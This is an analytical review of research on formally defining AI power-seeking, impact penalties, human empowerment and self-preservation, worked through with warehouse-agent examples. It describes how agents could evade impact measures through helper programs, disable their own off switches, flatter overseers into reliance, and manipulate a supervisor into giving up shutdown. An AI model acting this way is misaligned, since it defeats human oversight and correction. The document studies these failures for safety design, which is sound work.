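The off-switch test is the most relevant to power-seeking. The agent could not both finish its task and leave the switch alone, so it passed only if it let itself be shut down. AUP without a planning model failed because it looked only one step ahead, as in the warehouse calculation. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it does not penalise gains, and it failed the vase test because of its inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains.

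Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. This supports the claim that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is closely related to its ability to achieve others. But the planning agents had perfect models of tiny worlds, so these experiments don't test what happens when an agent's model misses an effect.

### SafeLife

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. Its task reward did not depend on the patterns of green cells. The side-effect score measured how far the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

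SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each a random reward. Turner and colleagues let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images, to reduce each view of the game to one number. That number was the reward for the only auxiliary goal. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain, and then trained the agent with the penalty, usually for another 3.9 million steps.

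The experiments compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms with no penalty. They also included a version of AUP whose auxiliary goal was a random function of the screen, and a "naive" agent penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each agent was usually trained five times on each of four sets of eight random levels.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | Naive agent |
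|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward |

AUP did best on the last task, where much of the change has nothing to do with the agent. The naive agent was penalised for all of that change and wandered erratically. On the other tasks the world was mostly static, so a penalty on every change measured nearly the same thing as the side-effect score.

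The results are encouraging but early. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and performance varied between sets of levels. More auxiliary goals had helped in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife the agent did poorly with more than two, which the researchers could not explain. When they made λ too large, the agent stopped moving. They also warn that the auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from the agent. SafeLife tests whether an agent disturbs green cells, not whether it gains power, since it has no off switch to disable and no assistant to build.

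Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, generalise the penalty by replacing attainable utilities with any scores that overseers, such as smaller language models, can give to an action. They also adjust λ automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. They prove that the long-run rate of harmful outcomes stays below a chosen target if the cautious default action is safe enough. In coding tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets. But the method needs someone to observe the harm. If an agent gains power without anyone noticing, the step counts as safe and λ falls.

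### An agent that can't see the whole world

AUP assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), extends it to agents that have only beliefs about the state. Let b∅ be the agent's prediction of the next state if it does nothing, and b′ its prediction after its action and any human reply. With k auxiliary functions uᵢ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

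(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b∅[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Suppose one function is 1 when the off switch works and 0 when it does not. If the agent's action lowers the probability that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6, this function contributes a difference of 0.3.

The formula averages before it compares, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the switch works, and considers an action that would break a working switch and repair a broken one. The probability would stay at 50 per cent, so this part of the penalty would be zero.

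The agent's beliefs can represent uncertainty about which state in its model is the real one, but not a state that is missing from the model. In Nayebi's examples, one function measures whether the environment could still shut the agent down, and another measures whether the agent's own values are unchanged. Designers would therefore also have to find the off switch and the values in the agent's ontology, a step that random auxiliary goals were meant to make unnecessary.

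The penalty is the fourth of five parts in the agent's utility function. From highest weight to lowest, the parts are waiting for human approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding impact and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain in a lower part can outweigh a loss in a higher one. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact is 0.01, avoiding impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task.

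For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no penalised impact. Much of this comes from the first part of the utility function, which rewards waiting directly.

He also gives a guarantee for many decisions that limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has a penalised impact, allowing for errors in the learned utilities and in planning. However, its conditions are very restrictive. One requires the safety margin for impact to be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum utility. This margin can be no larger than the weight on impact, and the required gaps between the weights make M more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/9, and γ less than 0.1.

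Such an agent values tomorrow's parcels at less than a tenth of today's. Even with no penalty, the warehouse agent leaves its switch alone when γ is below about 0.76, so the guarantee covers only agents that would not have disabled the switch anyway. The limit on the probability of failure also weakens quickly as the number of decisions grows. At γ = 0.05, one factor in it grows from 1 for a single decision to 421 for three and about 168,000 for five. Nayebi's design might still work for more patient agents, but this theorem doesn't show that it would.

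Any agents that the first one creates must inherit the same five-part utility function. A separate result, that the agent benefits people overall, assumes that human overseers always shut it down when they expect its action to do more harm than shutdown would. Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Ability in another system

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain. Stuart Armstrong's objection is that the agent may build another system and put the ability there.

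Suppose the warehouse agent writes a helper program that runs on an outside computer and delivers parcels by any means available. The helper also controls a lock on the agent's wheels, and lets the agent do only as much as it could have done before. The agent can still attain 6 for its auxiliary goal, so the measured change is zero, although the helper could attain 90. The agent can now do nothing for ever without penalty while the helper delivers the parcels.

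Armstrong shows that the objection applies to gains in ability but not to losses. The agent and a helper together can do at least as much as the agent alone, so if the agent has lost no ability, neither has the pair. But the pair may have gained a great deal even if the agent has gained nothing. He points out that the opposite would have been better for safety. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so a helper does not undermine it in this way, but it also does not limit gains in power.

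More generally, an agent can undermine the measure whenever it can restrict its own future actions. For example, it might leave a program running with access to the building's security system and then delete its own password. The agent's attainable utility falls back to normal, but the program still has access.

AUP does not count building an all-powerful helper to avoid penalties as a gain in power, but a definition of power should, whether or not an agent would choose that plan. Turner may be right to doubt that an agent would go that far just to avoid small penalties, and also notes that simple design changes have answered many earlier objections to AUP.

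### Repairs and their costs

Turner proposes using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. The agent could then no longer escape the penalty by getting better at its task while staying just as bad at an unrelated goal. His version ignores immediate reward, penalises only increases in what the agent could attain afterwards, and divides those increases by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

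This works well for the warehouse switch, because it deters the agent from disabling the switch or paying a contractor to do so, and the designers did not have to list either plan. Whether the agent works or does nothing today, it has a 90 per cent chance of still running tomorrow, when it could attain 900 parcels, for an average of 810. Working therefore has no penalty. If the agent disables the switch today, it could attain 1,000 parcels tomorrow, an increase of 190. Doing nothing for a day would lose it 900 − 0.9 × 810 = 171 parcels, so the penalty for disabling the switch is λ × 190/171, or about 1.11λ. With λ = 400, disabling the switch is worth 900 − 444 = 456 parcels, less than the 526 from ordinary work. Paying a contractor to disable it has the same penalty and is worth about 406.

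The penalty also applies when the agent gets better at its job in harmless ways. If its battery is nearly empty, charging it greatly increases the number of parcels the agent could deliver, so the penalty applies to charging too. The exemption for immediate reward is safe only if the agent can't do serious harm in a single step.

Armstrong describes how the agent could also defeat this version by programming a helper to adjust for the date it is finished. If the agent finishes the helper today, the helper keeps the agent idle for one day and then starts delivering parcels. If the agent pauses and finishes it tomorrow, the helper starts delivering immediately. Deliveries begin on the same day either way, so continuing to build has the same value as doing nothing, and no step is penalised.

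Designers could instead measure what the agent and its helpers could attain together. But the agent's model must then identify its helpers, which Armstrong considers very hard to specify. A contractor, a copied program and a script on someone else's server might all qualify, so the designers would have to decide which systems to count as part of the agent.

Nayebi's rule of inheritance makes a helper as cautious as the agent that created it, which avoids the need to measure the helper. The rule applies only when the model labels an action as creating a new agent. The model may have no such label for persuading an existing system to help or changing a few of its settings.

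Measuring changes in the world itself would also cover what a helper does, because the measure would count effects no matter who causes them. Armstrong's example is an impact measure based on a huge number of questions about the state of the world. But designers would have to choose those questions, and Turner wanted to avoid having to choose features.

The penalty could also measure what other people and systems can still do, as *Be Considerate* (2021) does. If the helper took over the loading bay and the staff could no longer use it, the penalty would include their loss even though the agent's own attainable utility had not changed.

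## Is people's power easier to specify than the agent's?

A penalty on people's losses covers losses caused through helpers, contractors or copied programs, and nobody has to decide which of these belong to the agent. Some researchers go further and would have the agent preserve or increase what people can attain, instead of limiting what the agent can attain.

People's power looks easier to specify than the agent's. A supervisor with a working off switch can keep the agent running or stop it, so an agent that values her options seems to have a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a special penalty for tampering with it. But designers still have to find people, their actions and their possible goals in the agent's world-model, and then choose how to count them.

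### Power as the goals a person can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) works this out in detail for an agent whose only objective is a measure of people's long-term power. The agent doesn't try to guess what people want, because their preferences change and their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them.

A possible goal is an event, meaning a set of states that someone might want to reach, such as "the urgent parcel has left by noon". A person's ability to achieve it is the probability that the event happens if she tries to bring it about. Every ability therefore lies between 0 and 1, and nobody counts for more by wanting things more intensely. One person's power is

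W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is her probability of achieving goal g and the sum covers all her possible goals. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. An exponent ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

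These probabilities allow for people's mistakes. The agent models a person as acting partly from habit and partly from a calculation that favours better actions without always finding the best one. She has fixed beliefs about how other people behave, which may be wrong. She also expects the agent to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this last assumption, which they don't defend as realistic, because it gives the agent a reason to commit itself, for instance by labelling its buttons, since every commitment lets people plan with more confidence.

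To combine several people, the agent adds up 2^−W for each of them and tries to keep the total low. This is the paper's suggested setting for an adjustable aversion to inequality. Suppose the supervisor can achieve four goals for certain and a driver can achieve two. The total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. If a change would give the supervisor eight goals and leave the driver with one, their W values would still add up to 3 bits, but the total would rise to 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, so the agent rejects the change. No gain for the supervisor could make up for leaving the driver with only one goal, because the driver's term alone would be 1, which is already more than 0.75.

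Another exponent discourages the agent from sacrificing people's power in one period to increase it in another. The agent also picks its actions partly at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, because always taking the top-scoring action could badly damage any aspect of power that the measure leaves out.

### Finding people in the model

The method takes the world-model as given. In a small world without loops, the agent can work backwards from the final states, calculating how people would pursue each goal, what they could achieve, and which of its own actions leaves them with the most power. In a larger world, it would learn people's behaviour first and its own policy second. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge. They are less certain about the second, because people's power depends on the agent's policy, which the agent is still adjusting in response to their power.

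They tried the learning method in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The agent treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. So the objective can lead the agent to help a person without knowing her goal, although the agent had no occasion to resist or mislead her in this world.

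Heitzig and Potham argue that their measure needs little understanding of meaning, since it relies mostly on states, actions and transition probabilities. The exceptions they name are people's habits, the balance between habit and calculation, and people's beliefs about each other. This list seems too short, because someone also has to specify which parts of the model are a person's actions and which events count as goals.

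They do choose the goals carefully. They decided against treating each single state as a goal, partly because doing so gives bad results when the model becomes more detailed. A small example, not theirs, shows the problem. The supervisor can choose between a running agent and a stopped one, which gives her 1 bit of power. A more detailed model also records which of three bays the stopped agent rolls into at random. If every state is a goal, she can achieve "running" for certain and each bay with probability 1/3. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3, so she has log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. Her measured power has fallen by more than half, although she can still do everything she could do before.

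If the goals are still the events "running" and "stopped", she keeps her 1 bit, but the agent must again find those events in the new model.

### What the agent does about its own off switch

Some of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham derive is what designers would hope for. Their agent limits how many options it gives a person, whereas one that simply maximised the number of options would give her too many. The limit is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks the option she means. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. She then picks correctly 53 per cent of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she would pick correctly only 17 per cent of the time and have 1.5 bits.

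The agent also asks for confirmation before carrying out an order, because asking catches mistakes and because an irreversible action would end the person's power to decide. In one simple case with a 10 per cent error rate, it asks twice and then obeys.

The agent's treatment of its own off switch is much less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham distinguish a button that pauses the agent from one that destroys it. The agent would usually keep the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too.

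A rough calculation for the warehouse shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose the supervisor can achieve eight goals with the agent's help and two without it, and that a working destroy button would add a ninth. Her score without the button is −1/8 a day, or −1.25 in total at γ = 0.9. With the button, it is −1/9 a day until she presses it and −1/2 a day from then on. The agent prefers to keep the button only if the chance that she presses it on a given day is below 1 in 243.

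Heitzig and Potham have the agent plan as if people's goals could change at any moment, with each new goal drawn from the list of nine. If all nine are equally likely, the agent expects the supervisor to use the switch about one day in nine. It therefore disables the switch to protect her future choices, whereas the parcel-counting agent did so to save parcels. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to protect its own existence too, and they mostly welcome this. But the switch is a weak safeguard if the agent leaves it working only while it expects nobody to use it.

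The objective doesn't limit the agent's own power either. An agent that does research and shares everything it finds may discover mostly things that only it can understand or use, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. The agent may also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people expect others to do and what others will do. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which a fault in training produces a world-model that overestimates people's abilities, so that measured power would rise without anyone being better off.

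### A formula that rewards ruin

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approached people's power through corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In 2024 he proposed that a person, the agent's "principal", has power when her values shape the world through her actions. His formula is

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

The calculation starts with two possible sets of values, v and v′, drawn from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. The principal acts on v in the first term, leading to outcome d, and on v′ in the second, leading to outcome d′. In both terms the world can also respond to v′ directly, for instance if a servant reads it in her face. The formula scores both outcomes by v, so it measures how much better the outcome is, by a given set of values, when her actions express those values.

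Harms illustrates this with a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time, and her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time. Her expected value is 44.5. If other values had determined her order, her expected value would have been 13.3, the average of the three foods, so her power is the difference, about 31. With perfectly obedient servants, it rises to about 57. If the servants ignore her orders and read her face to see what she wants, she always gets pizza but her power is zero. This matches the ordinary idea that someone whose decisions make no difference is powerless, however well others treat her.

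The formula alone would not stop an agent from brainwashing her. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by how similar her values were to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. He admitted that this was crude, since it discourages the agent even from talking to her about the history of philosophy. A reader added that it would also keep the agent from protecting her against other manipulators, who would have changed her values if the agent had done nothing. Harms replied that the comparison should cover only a short step, as if the agent had frozen for a minute, and that the agent could then build her a fortress if she asked for one.

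In 2025 he withdrew the formula because of the minus sign. Suppose the principal's actions reveal exactly the values behind them, and the agent is strong enough to bring about any outcome it likes. Let f(v′, r) be the outcome it chooses when it reads values v′ directly and her action reveals values r. The formula becomes

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, whatever the agent does. This is the ordinary case, in which a person's real values match the ones her actions reveal, so the agent loses nothing by doing harm in that case. When v and v′ differ, the second term subtracts the value of what the agent does in the matching case, as judged by some other set of values. The agent therefore gains by making the matching case terrible according to as many sets of values as possible.

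Suppose the supervisor wants either day service or night service, with equal probability. The service she wants is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and a wrecked warehouse is worth −100 whichever she wants. An agent that always obeys scores 0 when the two draws match and 1 when they differ, averaging 0.5. A second agent obeys when her actions and her real values disagree, and wrecks the warehouse when they agree. It scores 0 when the draws match and 1 − (−100) = 101 when they differ, averaging 50.5. In practice her actions and values nearly always agree, so the higher-scoring agent would nearly always wreck the warehouse.

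Harms considered two fixes. One was to delete the second term. In this example, obedience would then score 1 and wrecking −49.5. But if the principal's instructions were ambiguous, the agent would have a reason to serve whatever most simple values favour, which might mean gathering power until she clarified them. The other fix was to draw a third set of values, so that the values the agent reads in the second term no longer have to match the ones behind the action. Obedience then scores 0.5 and wrecking 0.25, but the gap would be the same if the wreck were a million times worse, because the damage lowers both terms equally. Harms objected that this version was more complicated, still had the minus sign, and did not seem to capture what people mean by power.

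He kept the formula only as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is the best target for an advanced AI. He found the error by accident while working on a toy problem, and none of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed it. Heitzig and Potham avoid this mistake, because wrecking the warehouse lowers the probability that the supervisor achieves either goal.

### What a person can guarantee

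Oberman defines people's power by what they could still secure if an AI turned against them. He considers an adviser that can only send messages. With probability ε the person does what the message says, and otherwise she acts on her own plan. Her guaranteed value for a utility function u, starting from situation x, is

W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u(x, ε)

where π is her policy and σ is the adviser's way of choosing messages. She picks the policy that does best against the worst possible messages. Her power is the whole collection of these values, one for each u, which reduces to the dominance order when ε is zero.

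Using the worst case is a moral choice as well as a mathematical one. Oberman takes it from the republican tradition in political philosophy, where a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. Suppose an adviser always tells the supervisor to do what she would have done anyway, and she follows the advice 30 per cent of the time. Her results don't suffer, but only 70 per cent of her decisions would be safe if the adviser changed. Oberman's measure counts this as a loss of power, but Heitzig and Potham's does not, because it estimates what people can achieve given what the agent will actually do. Heitzig and Potham suggest having their agent assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against people, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

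Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything she might have done herself. Her loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the adviser's influence and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, an influence of 5 per cent allows a loss of up to 5 out of a possible 10, because small effects in every round can add up.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

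For the warehouse agent, ε is a reasonable first stand-in for the supervisor's trust, which grows with use. Oberman models this growth by making the next round's influence (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how much a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round, the adviser can give a plain answer, which builds no reliance, or a flattering answer, which builds reliance but is slightly less useful. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which rises with her reliance.

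In his example, reliance does not fade during a session, and a flattering answer lowers approval by 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Approval is then 0.01 higher in every later round. With γ = 0.95 and a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gains from the 14 later rounds total 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round brings the total to 0.102. The best policy is therefore to give plain answers throughout a 15-round session, but to begin a 16-round session by building reliance.

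If the sessions never reset, Oberman's formulas imply that this adviser would flatter the person for 64 rounds and stop when it controlled a little over 47 per cent of her behaviour. A check at the start would find no influence. In the example, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the adviser always recommends the easy one. Her guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of her behaviour that the adviser controls, so she ends up with about 0.53.

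Oberman compares several safeguards. An outside limit on ε also limits how much of her guarantee the person being advised can lose. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes its reason to make her rely on it. Neither restores what she has already lost through the adviser's steering. If it has persuaded her to sign a contract she can't leave, resetting her trust doesn't cancel the contract.

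The switch between 15 and 16 rounds depends on invented parameters, and the model is deliberately simple. It uses one number for all the ways a person might trust an adviser. She either obeys a message or ignores it, so she can't infer from directions that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who could use messages this way could guarantee at least as much. The model also keeps her unaided skill and her wants constant. In reality her skill may fade with disuse, and Oberman leaves changes in her wants to future work.

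To apply the definition to a real supervisor, an agent would have to separate what she does on her own from what its advice makes her do. Oberman can assume this separation because the model contains one branch for each. In a detailed model of a person, the advice would be one of thousands of causes of what she does.

### Choices without causes

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that a good model of people would contain any such division. He argues that we ordinarily picture a person's will as a source of action that nothing else causes. In this picture, empowering someone means helping her get what she wants, and manipulating her means making her act in a way that traces back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to a colleague about what a button does and she presses it, we say the act was really Bob's.

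But decisions have causes, including hormones, upbringing and the last conversation a person had. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can predict someone, the less sense it makes to say that a choice began with her. He expects a capable AI to develop concepts that match the world closely, and to see people as systems that respond to circumstances like any other. The agent's model would then no longer include the idea of manipulation, much as it no longer included atoms in de Blanc's example. Byrnes believes that attainable utility preservation relies on the same idea of free choice.

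This argument is a weaker objection to formal measures of power than he suggests. They depend on what would happen if the supervisor pressed the switch, which a model can predict even if it gives her almost no chance of pressing it. They do not require her choice to be uncaused. The argument is a stronger objection to any definition of manipulation, which the measures of power don't supply. Suppose the warehouse agent spends a day persuading the supervisor that she will never want to stop it. The switch still works, and for every goal she might have, she can achieve as much as before. Her measured power is unchanged, but the agent has removed its risk of shutdown and gained a plan worth 900 parcels, just as if it had cut the wires.

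Byrnes considers several ways to draw the missing line. He objects to Harms's comparison with an agent that does nothing, because even true information can change what a person wants. He later added that this objection might be overstated and pointed to a reply from Harms. Designers could instead compare a person's views with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI to want it. An AI that did not care at all what people ended up wanting would come closest to the ordinary idea. However, he expects that we will need AIs to explain difficult new things to us, which they can't do well without caring whether we understand. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that cared about our understanding would also be steering what we want.

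Abram Demski's idea of "Vingean agency" is a way to keep agency in a scientific account by defining an agent as something whose results an observer can predict better than its individual steps. For example, an observer may be able to predict that a chess master will win without being able to predict the moves. This definition depends on the observer's limits, but so does temperature, which is still a respectable concept. Byrnes accepts that this might define agency but not that it identifies manipulation, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursued them cleverly, would still count as an agent.

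Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that an AI could learn what empowerment means for itself and apply the idea to people. Byrnes objected that an AI with a fixed goal can easily tell what counts as manipulation, since any change to the goal is bad for it, while people are still working out what they want. Cannell replied that self-empowerment alone would produce a dangerous AI, and that people can be empowered without being free from manipulation. An AI that tried to maximise people's power might sometimes do so best by manipulating them. He regards this as a trade-off for every approach to alignment, and compares it to raising children. That may be true, but it means that people's power can't define what the agent must leave alone.

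### Would every mind need a rule against manipulation?

In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, John Wentworth gives a reason to expect that a usable concept exists. He suggests that general intelligence works by splitting problems into subproblems and handing each to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy could often do better at its own subproblem by taking over the others. A mind whose parts did this would stop working, so any working mind must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, though he admits that his argument doesn't show what it is.

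Byrnes replies with the example of someone who wants to dry a wet sweater so she can look nice tonight. The highest heat would dry it in ten minutes but shrink it. She rejects that plan because she keeps the larger goal of looking nice in the back of her mind. Similarly, an AI could keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any plan that would bother the supervisor. Byrnes calls this the obvious approach, but worries that an AI with other goals could gradually shift those wishes.

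Wentworth answers that the part concerned with drying would pull attention away from the larger goal rather than delete it, and that people do lose sight of their purposes this way. Byrnes agrees, but says that people later notice the failure and learn from it.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his rule may not extend to people. The parts of one mind don't interfere with each other because the whole needs them all to do their jobs. If the warehouse agent's route planner took over its battery monitor, parcels would stop moving when the battery ran out. The agent has no such reason to leave the supervisor's wishes alone if it can deliver more parcels by changing them.

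Another commenter describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that doesn't rely on a concept of free choice. The agent considers the person's future selves after each action it might take, and takes an action only if the selves from all these possible futures approve of it on balance. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would fail this test, because the future self who saw it would like the result but nearly all the others would not. The commenter acknowledges that the method needs a way to weight the possible actions, and expects it to break down for extremely capable systems.

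The weights raise the same problem as counting states. Suppose the warehouse agent has 20 possible actions, one of which is a talk that would persuade the supervisor to give up her switch. Only one future self in 20 approves of the talk, so the agent doesn't give it. If a more detailed model distinguishes 200 wordings of the talk but doesn't split the other 19 actions, 200 of the 219 future selves approve, and the agent gives the talk.

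## Can an agent that must model itself be given a definition of self-preservation?

To exclude self-preservation, designers have to find the agent in its own world-model, just as they have to find people there to protect people's power. Many standard models don't contain the agent. In the framework behind AIXI, the agent and its environment are separate systems that exchange actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that such an agent is immortal, because its environment cannot alter or destroy it. The warehouse agent's model could include a robot with a battery and an off switch, but no state of that model would represent the end of the agent doing the planning.

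A real agent runs on a computer inside the world it models. It may have identical copies, and its program may change over time. AIXI can't represent even a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI that way. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn common claims about such failures into theorems.

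### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death in this framework without making the agent part of the world. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as explanations stop producing output, and no general procedure can exclude them, so its probabilities for its next percept may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.6 to seeing an open door and 0.3 to seeing a shut one, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a semimeasure.

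Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount as the probability that the agent dies at that step, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. After a history h and an action a, this probability is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

where ν gives the probability of each percept e.

They compare this with the more familiar model of death as a state the agent can enter but never leave. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second one that assigns the missing probability to a "death percept", which gives a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Any given policy has the same value in both environments, because the steps after death add no reward. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero, even though its designers never specified one.

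This is attractive for a definition because, as Martin and colleagues observe, the agent can reason about death without an explicit representation of it, let alone one its designers could read. Designers could penalise any action that lowers L compared with doing nothing. The penalty would cover cutting the wires and hiring a contractor to cut them. It would also cover charging the battery, since a flat battery ends the percepts too.

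### Subtracting one from every reward

Since death always counts as zero, whether the agent avoids it depends on whether the total reward it expects from living is positive or negative. Suppose the agent expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 each, without discounting. Living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, each step is worth −0.6. Living is then worth −6 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

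Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its true environment. With non-negative rewards, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if another action has positive value. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one is available. In most models, subtracting a constant from every reward would make no difference. If death were an explicit state, the designers would subtract 1 there as well, so ten steps of death would be worth −10, which is worse than −6.

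Subtracting a constant cannot make the agent indifferent to death in every situation it might meet. Subtracting 0.4 would work in the example, since ten steps of life would then be worth 0. But the same agent would try to survive whenever it expected 0.5 a step and try to die whenever it expected 0.3.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard. These would make an agent prefer death, so once it was competent enough it would destroy itself instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden act. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and would need a relatively safe way to die. For example, a warehouse agent that couldn't reach its own off switch might start a fire to make the supervisor press it.

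### What a survivor comes to believe

A penalty on lowering L also depends on the agent's estimate of L, and surviving distorts that estimate. Suppose the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of switching the agent off each evening. The agent starts by giving equal probability to this risky hypothesis and to the safe hypothesis that she never will. Every night it survives is evidence for the safe hypothesis. Only a shutdown could disprove the safe hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own shutdown. After 30 nights, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 0.9³⁰/(1 + 0.9³⁰), or about 4 per cent, and estimates its risk for the next evening at 0.4 per cent.

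If the agent gets its first chance to disable the switch at that point, it values ordinary work at about 981 parcels and disabling the switch at 900, so it leaves the switch alone, even though the true values are still 526 and 900. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIXI. While AIXI survives, its belief in a risky environment never rises relative to its belief in a safe version of the same environment. Its estimated chance of death, given the actions it takes, approaches zero whatever the true risk.

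The result doesn't extend to actions the agent avoids. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about what jumping does, so it may go on believing that it would die. Similarly, a warehouse agent that has never entered the server room may still expect the supervisor to switch it off if it does. It would then have a reason to disable the switch before going in, no matter how many evenings it had gone without being switched off.

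### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability means death. A program that stops producing output might describe a world in which the agent dies, or it might just be a poor predictor. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and they consider it just as natural to treat it as total ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures.

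The choice can change the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent values missing probability at the worst rewards it might still receive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst is 0 per step, the same value as death, so the agent still avoids missing probability. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst is −1 per step. Ten steps of ignorance are then worth −10, so the agent prefers to live and receive −6, and the reversal no longer occurs.

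If L measures ignorance, the agent lowers it by moving from an aisle its hypotheses can't predict to one they can. A penalty on lowering L would therefore also discourage the agent from staying where it understands its surroundings, which has little to do with survival.

### Code that the world can rewrite

A different approach puts the agent's program into the environment. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can read the agent's code but not write it. The agent can modify its own code, though, and might leave itself unable to pursue its goal, which is one sense in which it can die. A companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), lets the environment rewrite the code as well.

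Ring and Orseau define self-preservation explicitly through a "survival agent", whose utility at each step is 1 if its current code is identical to its original code and 0 otherwise. A computer can easily check this by comparing two strings, but the definition is a poor match for survival in the ordinary sense. Correcting one typing error in the code would count as death. The definition also can't represent an off switch, which leaves the code intact but stops it running. In their model, an infinitely fast device outside the world runs whatever code the environment contains, so nothing in the world can stop it.

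They also argue that an agent with a different goal can behave exactly like the survival agent. Suppose a reward-seeking agent has a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own inputs. It sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can then lose reward only if something changes the code that controls the box. In their simple case, the only alternative to the agent's own code is a "simpleton" program that makes the box show 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best policy for getting reward is also the best for surviving. The agent's utility function doesn't refer to its code, so it contains no survival term that designers could delete.

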